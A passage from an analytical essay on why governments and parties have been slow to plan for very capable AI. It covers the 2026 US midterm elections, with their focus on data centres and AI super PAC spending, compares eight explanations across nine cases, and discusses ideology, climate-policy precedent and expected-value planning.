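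The argument for blaming campaigners is stronger for 2023 to 2025. Voters had used chatbots by then, and parties were writing their 2024 manifestos without any organised group of voters asking them about superintelligence. A public campaign might have got the subject a paragraph in those manifestos. It probably would not have changed policy on pensions, for example, because campaigners had no proposals for them. They asked for tests, treaties and limits on AI companies, which a party could put in its chapter on AI, and left others to work out how very capable AI would affect the rest of the manifesto.

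## The United States elections of November 2026

AI hardly figured in the American elections of 2024. The election forecaster Nate Silver had spoken to dozens of people about AI for a book, and some expected it to become a major source of political conflict that year. "It pretty clearly wasn't," he wrote in January 2025. By then Sanders had mentioned AI once on X, in passing, and Ocasio-Cortez had posted about it once, to complain about deepfakes. Silver thought 2024 was probably the last election in which AI would matter so little.

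In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Of those surveyed, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked AI or data centres.

### A new subject for campaigns

In August the Washington Post analysed about 1,200 websites of candidates for Congress and governor. AI or data centres came up in nearly 40% of races, and candidates paid AI more attention than Israel, manufacturing or racism, according to *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見* in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) adds that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI, and that data centres made up by far the largest share of their AI policies.

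The Post also sorted the positions by subject and party. The figures in Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About* are almost certainly each party's share of the candidates who raised a subject, because each pair adds up to 100%, though Gizmodo presents them as how often each party's candidates raised it. On this reading, Democrats were 90% of the candidates who wrote about AI's broad harms, 84% of those who wrote about data centres and 72% of those who wrote about jobs. They were also 70% of those who wrote about AI's benefits, so much of the gap comes from Democrats writing more about AI in general. The exception was China and national security, where 76% were Republicans.

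On television the parties were much closer. An NPR analysis in KERA News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent over $45 million between January and August on ads that mentioned data centres. More than $22 million supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats. Over half of the Republican money went to Georgia, while Democrats ran nearly twice as many ads, in more states. Both parties told voters that data centres got too many tax breaks and drove up electricity bills.

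One of these Republicans was Byron Donalds, the nominee for governor of Florida, whose supporters paid over $2.5 million for an ad promising to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the AI industry's largest political fund had given money to a committee that supported him.

Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which Democrats' ads attacked the industry (*The AI Election*, 2026). It found only two ads that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that attacking the industry worked. That is plausible, but campaigns also copy each other. Just before the election, operatives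 from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were doing poorly with voters.

### What the polls measured

Estimates of how many voters cared about AI ranged from under 1% to over half. The table combines figures from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a post-election analysis by the libertarian think tank Cato Institute (2026), and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

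| Poll | What voters assessed | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Gallup, autumn | The importance of 11 issues | Tenth, ahead of climate change |
| NBC exit poll, November | How large a factor the issue was in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |

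These results are compatible. A voter who can name only one issue has to rank AI above the cost of living to choose it, whereas a voter in the exit poll could call every issue on the list crucial. Cato notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Although 56% of voters called AI crucial or major, that share may therefore have been among the lowest on the list, and many voters apparently rated several issues highly.

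Polls that allow several answers also produce larger numbers. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), registered voters picked the five issues they thought "most important for the President and Congress to focus on", and the leading issue got 57%. A figure for AI from that survey can't be compared with NBC's 3%.

It is also unclear what voters in the exit poll had in mind. Reason describes the question as about AI data centres, while Cato describes it as about AI and data centres. Someone who feared superintelligence and someone who feared a noisy data centre nearby could both have answered "crucial". The two worries tend to go together. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Those who thought AI would help society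 were more open to one.

### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors had prepared for a different campaign. Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to influence who would write AI laws. Leading the Future, which wants a light national standard and opposes letting states take the lead, started in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which supports tougher rules, started a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the company's money not go to elections.

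Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024 and helped to unseat several Democrats, including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. A group raises a very large fund, attacks a few prominent opponents and rewards friends in both parties, which makes other politicians wary of opposing it. The ads seldom mention the donors' real interest. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) reports that the ads typically told Democratic voters that a candidate would stand up to Trump, and Republican voters that Trump had endorsed one. This part of the AI industry's spending therefore did little to inform voters about AI.

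Leading the Future's prominent opponent in 2026 was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, as a state assembly member and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8 million against him. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office attributes the spending largely to Bores's push for a stricter version of the act, since the group supported the weaker version that became law.

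Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, but claimed that the "AI oligarchs" had failed to frighten people (WYSU, 2026). The race is weak evidence that the industry can defeat anyone who regulates it. Birnbaum and Allison report for Bloomberg that Public First's Democratic arm spent over $15 million on Bores's behalf, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher was also the favourite, and his former employer Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million towards his candidacy.

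Some of the advertising for Bores was also about present-day complaints. A group funded by the billionaire Chris Larsen ran ads for him that blamed AI for "giant data centers, draining our water supply, relentless noise", and for the loss of millions of jobs. Bores was known for a law about the risks of the most powerful models, but the group evidently thought that complaints about water and noise would win more votes.

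Sledge's analysis of federal records shows that spending fell sharply after the primaries. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

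Observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. In a poll paid for by a rival group, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. Another, more ordinary explanation is that primaries decide who wins safe seats, so a group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to spend early. But Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election, which suggests that it was holding back.

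So money only partly explains what politicians left unsaid. It didn't stop candidates from attacking data centres, including one whom the industry had helped. It may have discouraged some from proposing rules for AI models. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who believed that Leading the Future had targeted him over his proposed regulation, told Birnbaum and Allison that the spending created a "chilling effect". But in May he joined most of his colleagues in voting to require outside audits of AI developers.

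### The results

Democrats won both houses of Congress and ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that all three winning candidates for governor had taken a hard line on data centres.

The change was sharpest in Texas. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". During the 2026 campaign he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and promised a proper moratorium, and she won the election. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate after a campaign in which Democrats attacked the Republican senator, Jon Husted, over tax breaks for data centres.

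It is much harder to show that the issue caused these victories. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' success to voters' unhappiness with the economy, Trump's tariffs and immigration enforcement, and the war against Iran, and doesn't mention AI. Climate Power, a campaign group, said its own exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports from NBC's figures that Democrats led on every issue except immigration, so a lead on data centres was unexceptional. Most Republicans also told CBS that they didn't want a data centre nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

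Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had adopted the same position, so the ads no longer set Democrats apart. The ads were also concentrated in states with close races, where any Democrat would expect a smaller margin than in a safe seat. The comparison is too crude to show that the ads lost votes, but it doesn't support the claim that they won many.

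### The local votes on data centres

Voters voted directly on data centres in 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. Reason reports that opponents of data centres won all but two. Monterey Park, California, had already approved a permanent ban in June with more than 86% of the vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The Cato Institute argues that opponents of AI have read too much into the local votes on data centres. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, which would be just over half of the total if Cato and Reason counted the same votes. Some measures were bans, while others only required approval or decided zoning questions. Cato thinks communities are entitled to reject data centres, but it objects when Sanders and others treat local refusals as support for a national ban.

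Cato is right about the inference, because residents who reject a building next door may be happy to have it elsewhere, and measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised. The concentration in Ohio matters less, because other evidence shows the opposition is national. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas agreed in the states for which CBS published figures.

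The measures are even weaker evidence of attitudes to future AI, because a resident can vote against a data centre over its noise and electricity use without considering what its computers will be able to do in 2030.

### What voters were worried about

Electricity prices were the main theme of the advertising. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that prices rose by 6.9% in 2025 and that data centres accounted for about 40% of the growth in power demand. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 77% of Americans were concerned that data centres would raise electricity costs. This complaint is about the data centres that run existing AI, and it would remain even if AI stopped improving.

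Company power was the other large theme. Tech Oversight found that ads most often connected Big Tech and data centres either to the cost of living or to corruption. Democrats attacked executives for financing Trump's inauguration and the new White House ballroom. They also attacked Republicans in Congress for giving the industry tax breaks while cutting spending on health care. Such attacks would work equally well against an unpopular industry with an ordinary product. Tech Oversight compares them to the Democrats' campaign against health insurers in 2018.

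The concern about children also involved products already on sale. Parents worried about chatbots that encouraged addiction or self-harm, and people with elderly parents worried about scams. Candidates could respond by proposing safety tests and liability rules.

Fears about jobs are harder to classify. GZERO Media reports that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce employment, and that Anthropic's chief executive has warned AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told Birnbaum and Allison that there was hardly a better "bogeyman" than robots taking over and leaving people without work. These fears are about the future, and some people who hold them may well expect very capable AI. Others may expect something like the loss of factory work, which was painful but left most people employed.

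Loss of control was the least common subject in the campaign, though Tech Oversight lists warnings about AI's dangers among the newer messages it found in Democratic ads. The subject also reached national politics late. By September, when Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, campaigns had been running ads about electricity bills for months.

### Two readings of the campaign

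The best account of voters who did raise AI comes from Tom Perriello, a former congressman who ran again in Virginia. He wrote in The New Republic in September that he had planned to leave AI out of the first months of his campaign and talk about the price of groceries, health care and rent. But in his first week, voters asked him about AI at every event. At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, or more than half if questions about data centres are included.

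Perriello heard about addicted children, scams, lost jobs and, increasingly, human extinction. At a farmers' market, a 73-year-old watermelon grower was discussing fertiliser and diesel prices when he brought up "rogue bots" that he said might "just kill us all". Perriello concluded that these were the first American elections in which AI was a defining issue.

Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, had predicted in March that AI would play a more modest role, as "background music" that made people more anxious about the economy without dominating the campaign. He thought the main AI issues for voters would be data centres, including their effect on electricity prices, and the protection of workers.

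Perriello's account needs some caution because he may have attracted voters who shared his interest in AI. He had studied AI policy at Stanford and admitted he had spent years looking for excuses to talk about it. People who attend town halls are also more political than most. But other candidates had similar experiences. William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan, told OPB (*Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, 2026) that he hadn't expected data centres to be part of his campaign until voters kept bringing them up. A Republican pollster quoted by World Journal saw the same pattern in focus groups in late 2025, where one person would complain about AI unprompted and the others would join in.

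The polls favour Daponte-Smith's forecast, because a defining issue should be the first priority of more than 3% of voters. Perriello's explanation is also closer to Daponte-Smith's than his conclusion suggests, because he thinks Americans experience AI as accelerating problems they already have, such as automation, screen addiction and concentrated wealth. Perriello's evidence does show that some voters wanted to talk about extinction when very few ads mentioned it, so candidates can't claim that nobody was interested.

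### Present AI or very capable AI?

Most of the campaign was about AI as it already existed. Data centres dominated candidates' websites and advertising, and the usual objections concerned bills, water, noise and tax breaks. Candidates who campaigned on these issues treated AI as an ordinary, if unwelcome, industry, which is still the second degree of incorporation. Those who added safety tests or rules for chatbots reached the third degree, as the Democrats' 2024 platform had.

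Even the demand for jobs usually stopped short of the fourth. Perriello wrote that Americans want work for themselves and their children that pays enough to support a family without debt. That is reasonable, but a programme built on it assumes there will be enough such work. Some progressives in Congress had allowed for a shortage by proposing to tax AI or take a public stake in it, but the ads' most common messages were about prices and corruption.

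The campaign also shows that politicians can change policy quickly. Abbott changed his within about a year. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro went from supporting data centres to restricting them after his Republican opponent attacked him as too friendly to technology firms, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Both men were responding to buildings that voters could see and bills that voters received every month. Voters have nothing similar to react to with very capable AI, at least until it arrives.

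### What Democrats have promised since

The new majority takes office in January 2027, and its leaders don't appear to have published a common programme on AI. Cato reports that some Democrats quickly called for hearings or restrictions. The most ambitious demands, for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, have come mainly from progressives who were already making them.

A national moratorium on new data centres has gained at least one supporter outside that group. Frank Pallone, a centrist from New Jersey and the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy and technology, faced a primary opponent who accused him of doing nothing about rising electricity bills. Pallone won in June and backed the moratorium a few weeks later, against the wishes of his party's leaders. Other Democrats may not support it. As of June, two Senate candidates endorsed by Sanders, Abdul El-Sayed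 in Michigan and Graham Platner in Maine, had not backed it. El-Sayed said he didn't want to leave policymaking to people who would impose no limits.

Cato expects the White House to resist broad regulation, and sees more room for agreement on privacy, children's use of chatbots, and limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of these would require Congress to revise its assumptions about wages or pensions. Cato also expects more activity in the states, where legislators have introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. Hinojosa made one of the most definite promises of any winner, a moratorium in Texas that would limit how many new data centres the state accepts, regardless of what she believes about the AI that would run in them.

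## Which explanations fit the cases

Some politicians don't plan for very capable AI because they don't expect it, while others may expect it and still do nothing. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025), from an Australian defence think tank, calls countries "complacent or politically paralysed" over AI. New evidence could prompt a complacent government to start planning, but it would do little if the government is paralysed.

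Four of the proposed explanations concern why politicians may not believe the warnings. Experts disagree about AI, earlier alarms about automation proved false, the companies that warn about AI also sell it, and the campaigners who took the warnings seriously long kept away from voters. The other four could hold back even a convinced politician: short terms in office, the habit of treating AI as if it were an older issue, the industry's money, and an ideology that depends on human labour.

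### Eight explanations and nine cases

The table restates each explanation as a claim that evidence could disprove. The nine cases are the automation programmes of 1964 to 2020, parliaments and manifestos, official budget forecasts, the American left, the American right, the European Union, China, AI risk campaigners, and the 2026 elections. A case appears only where it bears on the claim.

| Explanation | Claim that could fail | Cases that fit | Cases that count against it |
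|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree, and AI has no body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Governments won't endorse a disputed forecast | Budget forecasts | The EU: the Commission's president endorsed one in a speech about the budget |
| Earlier alarms were false | People who reject the forecast point to past failures | Budget forecasts, American right | Automation programmes: later writers renewed an alarm that had already failed |
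| The companies that warn also sell | People who trust the companies plan for very capable AI first | Part of the American left | American right and EU: both listened to executives and kept ordinary budgets |
| Campaigners avoided politics | Programmes change once campaigners go to the public | Campaigners, American left: bills to ban superintelligence | Elections: few candidates changed anything outside their AI policies |
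| Short terms | Governments without competitive elections plan for it first | None clearly | China; budget forecasts that run for fifty years |
| Old issues | A party's AI policy follows its earlier programme | Parliaments, American left and right, EU, China, elections | American right: Trump's attempt to override state laws |
| Industry money | Politicians stay quiet where the industry spends most | Elections, on rules for AI models | Elections, on data centres; China and budget forecasts, where nobody needs campaign money |
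| AI undermines ideologies | Politicians who expect mass job losses still rely on jobs | American left and right, elections | Automation programmes that did without jobs; budget offices with no ideology to defend |

Short electoral terms and industry money fit the cases worst. Short terms don't explain slow planning by China's government, which doesn't face competitive elections, or by British forecasters, who look ahead to the 2070s. Industry money doesn't explain why pension projections leave out AI, since no company has to pay for that to happen.

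Distrust of the AI companies is a poor explanation for slow planning by the Trump administration and the European Commission. The administration has close allies in the industry, and the Commission took its date for human-like reasoning from three executives. If distrust were the main obstacle, these two should have revised their budgets first, but they did not. Distrust does help to explain why left-wing magazines dismissed chatbots.

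False alarms better explain why officials have been slow to plan. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century and have kept postponing the date. For a long time this was a good reason to ignore such predictions. In recent years, however, forecasters have moved their dates closer instead of postponing them.

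The campaigners' absence explains some of the timing, but not why pension policy stayed the same, since campaigners had no proposals for it. Some campaigners still prefer to focus on influencing the elite. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes persuading the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine how much political will there is.

The habit of treating AI as an older issue fits the most cases, but this is weak evidence because a party has so many old positions that almost any AI policy will resemble one of them. A case where a politician's old position contradicted their own stated forecast would be more convincing. Sanders's committee staff come close, because they predicted the loss of nearly 100 million jobs and then recommended pensions that people earn through long employment.

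The cases also suggest a ninth explanation, which extends Chueri and Törnberg's point that few people have lost out to AI so far. Politicians may respond quickly to losses that voters can see, such as higher electricity bills, and hardly at all to losses that experts predict. This also fits the 1960s, when alarm about automation grew while unemployment was visibly high and faded when unemployment fell, although computers kept improving.

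### What political programmes take for granted

The explanation from ideology concerns assumptions that politicians seldom state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the best-known version, which starts from the question of why governments and companies look after ordinary people at all.

1. People are useful. An educated worker pays more tax and earns more profit for an employer, so a government gets a return on schools, roads and honest courts.
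2. Usefulness gives people bargaining power. They can leave a bad employer, and a government that mistreats them damages its own economy and army.
3. A government that lives off oil gets much less from its people's work. It needs enough workers to run the wells and the port, and can neglect everyone else.
4. If AI did most work, governments would live off taxes on AI companies. They would all be in roughly the oil state's position, and this resource wouldn't run out.

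A common answer is that people will always want other people to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers as much as ever, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for them.

They support the argument with older changes in technology. Bronze weapons were effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and rulers who needed mass armies had to share more power. Economic inequality then fell. If the pattern is general, people's political standing depends partly on whether the powerful need them.

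The evidence from oil states is mixed. The Intelligence Curse compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists who made the comparison attribute generous welfare in such states to rulers' fear of revolt. Norway did even better because it was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil. Another study found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere.

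So the fourth step doesn't necessarily follow in a country where people can vote. Voters could keep their influence after losing their economic value, at least while elections remained free. Drago and Laine accept that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but doubt that good institutions alone will be enough in most countries.

*Position* (2026), which supports a token tax like Casar's, makes the same comparison less carefully. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Oman. Its main proposal is that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to care about citizens, but a government that depends on revenue from an AI tax is the kind of government the paper warns about. A tax would therefore protect people better if the law also gave them a right to part of the revenue.

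### Liberals, socialists and conservatives

Liberals want a state that protects people's freedom to pursue their own aims. They have always had a moral argument for this, but they also have a practical one. Adam Smith pointed out that the butcher and the baker provide dinner out of self-interest. Similarly, a government that wants a rich country has a selfish reason to educate people and leave them free to invent and trade. If AI did the inventing and trading, the practical argument would weaken, and the case for freedom would depend more on the moral one.

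Liberals also depend on people to restrain the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that citizens supply a government with taxes, the people who keep order, and the people who run the legal system. A president who wants to jail opponents needs police officers to make the arrests and judges to convict, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check, even if the constitution stayed the same.

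Equal opportunity has a similar weakness. Rich investors now have to find talented people and persuade them to cooperate, which lets some people who start with nothing become rich or powerful. Drago and Laine expect this to end if investors can buy copies of an AI that is better than any founder or scientist. Everyone might still have the legal right to start a company, but hardly anyone without capital could compete.

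LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends liberal institutions against such pessimism. It argues that writers on the far future make too little use of economics, political science and law, and that bad outcomes look less likely with these tools. But it also expects liberals to update their institutions, "perhaps radically", and to find a place for AIs in the economy and in politics. A liberal party that took this seriously would have to rewrite much more of its programme than the chapter on technology.

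Socialists depend on labour in a different way. In the traditional account, workers produce the wealth and owners keep too much of it. Workers can change this because owners need them. When miners or dockers strike, production stops and the owners lose money every day until they settle. Unions used that power to win higher wages, and the labour parties they supported built much of the welfare state.

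*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) argues that AGI would stop being a tool for workers and become capital, which can expand without wages or collective bargaining. A strike by people whose work a machine can do costs the owner little. The socialist aim of common ownership would become more relevant, because ownership would decide who had an income. But socialists would lose their usual means of achieving it and would need to win elections instead, preferably while workers could still strike.

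Conservatives depend less on labour markets and more on families, congregations, neighbourhoods and nations. Besides fearing rapid change, they face the problem that these institutions last partly because people need one another. Children need parents and teachers, old people need relatives, apprentices need masters, and a country needs young people willing to defend it. If AI met most of these needs well and cheaply, people would have fewer reasons to keep the family or the parish going, even if nobody had attacked them. Conservatives who value self-reliance have a further difficulty, since they usually expect adults to earn a living.

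Each tradition has ideas it could use to build an answer. Liberals can insist on rights that don't depend on a person's usefulness, socialists can demand a share of ownership for everyone, and conservatives can protect institutions for their own sake. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

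It is less clear that these conflicts have caused the delay. The nine cases include no record of a politician who accepted the forecast, saw that it threatened the party's ideology and dropped the subject. Budget offices have no such ideology, but they also leave out very capable AI because they base their estimates on past growth. The left-wing writers who welcomed full automation show that an ideology can adapt. The conflict probably affects the quality of programmes more than their timing. It helps explain why politicians who predict the end of most jobs then promise better ones.

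### How long climate change took

Climate change gives some idea of how fast politics normally responds to a warning from scientists. Discussion of climate change and of very capable AI began in similar ways. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers warned him that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. At about the same time, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design ever better machines.

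| Stage | Climate change | Very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1965 | Mid-1960s |
| Prominent warning | 1988: the NASA scientist James Hansen tells the Senate that warming has begun | 2023: leading researchers and company heads warn of extinction |
| Party platforms | 1988: the Democrats mention the greenhouse effect | 2024: both American parties mention AI, but not AGI |
| First tax based on the problem | 1990: Finland's carbon tax | None by December 2026 |
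| Binding law | 2008: Britain's Climate Change Act sets limits for the whole economy | 2024: the EU's AI Act sets safety duties for the most powerful models |

Politicians have not been slower to act on AI than on climate change, counting from the prominent warnings about each. They passed a binding law on powerful AI models within about a year, but took twenty years to pass a national climate law with long-term limits. However, Britain's emissions limits affect transport, housing, farming and energy, so policies in those areas had to take climate change into account, while the AI Act leaves other policies unchanged. A fair comparison would measure the time until a country first revises its tax or welfare system because of very capable AI, and no country has done so.

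The answer also depends on the starting date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the subject well known among technology executives in 2014. The platforms of 2024, ten years later, still left out superintelligence. A platform included climate change in 1988, the same year as Hansen's testimony, but scientists could by then point to thirty years of rising carbon dioxide measurements, and nothing comparable existed for AI in 2014.

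Climate change took longest to reach budgets. EU leaders first agreed in 2013 to spend at least a fifth of a long-term budget on climate goals, 25 years after Hansen spoke. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility published its first detailed fiscal scenarios for climate change in 2021. By that standard, a budget office that has published no scenario for very capable AI by 2026 isn't unusually slow.

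The history of climate policy is also a test of the idea that politicians are waiting for an expert body. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, but Finland introduced its carbon tax in January 1990, several months before the panel's first report. In 1997, after two reports, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits. So a panel is neither necessary nor sufficient for action, though it might still help a finance ministry defend an unpopular assumption.

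Venzon, in *We Built Green Parties to protect the Environment*, asks why nobody has founded an equivalent party for AI. The history of the German Greens suggests what such a party could do and how long it could take. In the 1990 election, just after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they put up posters saying that everyone else was talking about Germany while the Greens talked about the weather. The subject looked eccentric at the time, and they lost all their seats in the west. They entered government in 1998, and the next year the coalition raised energy taxes and used most of the revenue to lower pension contributions.

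Politicians may not have that much time to plan for very capable AI. If they took twenty years from 2023, as Britain did from 1988, they would finish in 2043. The chance that very capable AI arrives by then is 95% on the short forecast used earlier for 30-year policies and 30% on the long one. Ordinary political speed looks adequate on the long forecast, as long as governments start now, but far too slow on the short one.

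### The case that the delay is justified

Many critics think politicians already give AGI too much attention. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy 2023, Carnegie Endowment) argues that time and political capital are limited, so a government that works on superintelligence will neglect something else. Its example is the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and left the companies largely free of obligations for the products they were selling.

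O'Shaughnessy also worries about how a government would act if it believed superintelligence was near. It might accept a more dangerous confrontation with China over chips, or require licences that only the largest companies can afford. Decisions would probably move to security bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. Some of his technical doubts look weaker now, but his political worries don't depend on how good the models of 2023 were.

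AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the use of automated systems, takes a similar position. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that AI has long-term risks but object to making AGI the sole focus. They think people who argue for this focus begin by giving AGI a certain probability and, a few pages later, quietly treat its arrival as a fixed assumption to which every other policy must adapt. Yet building AGI is a choice, which governments could encourage or prevent.

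Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they distrust probabilities for an event with no precedent, because a survey of experts collects only opinions. The problem is worse when someone multiplies a 1% chance by the value of all future generations, because the product outweighs every present concern, however weak the evidence for the 1%.

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, calls the prediction of superintelligence a strategy for power. Executives who say that AGI is inevitable and dangerous can present themselves as the only people competent to build it. Meanwhile, warehouse workers are managed through tracking software and content moderators suffer psychological harm. He proposes that workers help decide how employers use such software, and that citizens' assemblies have authority over controversial uses such as facial recognition. Communities could adopt both measures whether or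 not AGI arrives.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines how writers create this sense of inevitability. It covers 31 English-language texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT appeared: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by people who feared catastrophe, 5 by critics and 3 with several views. The enthusiasts and those who feared catastrophe disagreed about whether AI would save or destroy the world, but both groups described a single future that was approaching fast. Democracies need time to argue and alternatives to choose from. In an emergency they have neither, and power goes to whoever seems best able to respond, in this case the AI companies.

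Their other main point is that if AI threatens or benefits all of humanity equally, nobody in particular has a reason to organise. Political movements usually form around a group with a shared interest, such as tenants, miners or farmers. The American elections of 2026 partly support this. People who lived near proposed data centres organised and won local votes, while very few campaign advertisements were about the danger to humanity as a whole.

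These authors hand-picked their texts, so the study can't show how common such language is or whether it has changed what voters think. They also don't recommend inaction. Their technical evidence is mostly about GPT-4-generation models, so their confidence that AGI is distant is less persuasive than their account of democracy.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the same criticism to the critics. They compare a text from a group that fears extinction, one from an investor who wants faster development, and one from an institute that studies AI's present harms. They conclude that each outlook narrows the choices: the first favours central control, the second rejects regulation, and some scholars in the third tradition regard AI's harms as so deeply rooted that reform seems futile. Three texts are a small sample, but they show that people can make present conditions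 look inevitable, as well as future ones.

In the nine cases, AGI has not crowded out present problems very much. Members of parliament mostly discussed adoption and training, and American candidates mostly discussed data centres. The claim that AGI crowds out present problems fits safety institutes and summits better. Late technical standards were the main reason the EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit but not those for the most powerful models, so the postponement adds little support for the claim.

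### Planning for a probability

The democratic objection is strongest against politicians who treat AGI as certain. It applies to von der Leyen's "we expect" and to the executives whom the AI Now Institute criticises for using AGI to end arguments. A government can avoid the mistake by planning for several futures and saying how likely it thinks each one is. O'Shaughnessy himself compares superintelligence with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which nobody can prove or rule out. Governments still prepare for that invasion by holding exercises and building chip factories elsewhere, without announcing that war is inevitable.

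A preparation is worth making if its cost is lower than the expected benefit:

cost now < probability that AI arrives × benefit if it does

Suppose ten economists could write a scenario for the EU's next budget for €2 million. The long forecast gives a 16% chance of very capable AI by the end of that budget in 2034. At that probability, the scenario would pay for itself if it saved more than €12.5 million when AI arrived, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the proposed budget. Stopping all AI development for ten years would cost far more, so a government could justify it only if the probability or the danger were much greater.

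Nobody can measure the 16%, as Müller and Spielkamp would point out. But leaving AI out of a budget also assumes a probability, one close enough to zero to ignore. Their objection to enormous imagined benefits doesn't apply here, because a pension fund can lose only a finite amount of money.

A low probability of AGI also limits how much priority its supporters can claim for it. *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 20% chance within three decades should make AGI the most important factor in debates about the future. That claim is too strong, because at 20% a future without AGI in that period is still four times as likely, and people in it will need pensions, hospitals and sea walls.

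Parliaments could make such plans more democratic by voting on what would trigger them. Tax revenue could be one trigger, alongside the fall in wages suggested earlier. The Intelligence Curse notes that corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A parliament could require a review of pensions and taxes if corporate taxes passed, say, 20% of revenue while wages shrank as a share of national income. Members could debate the threshold before an emergency.

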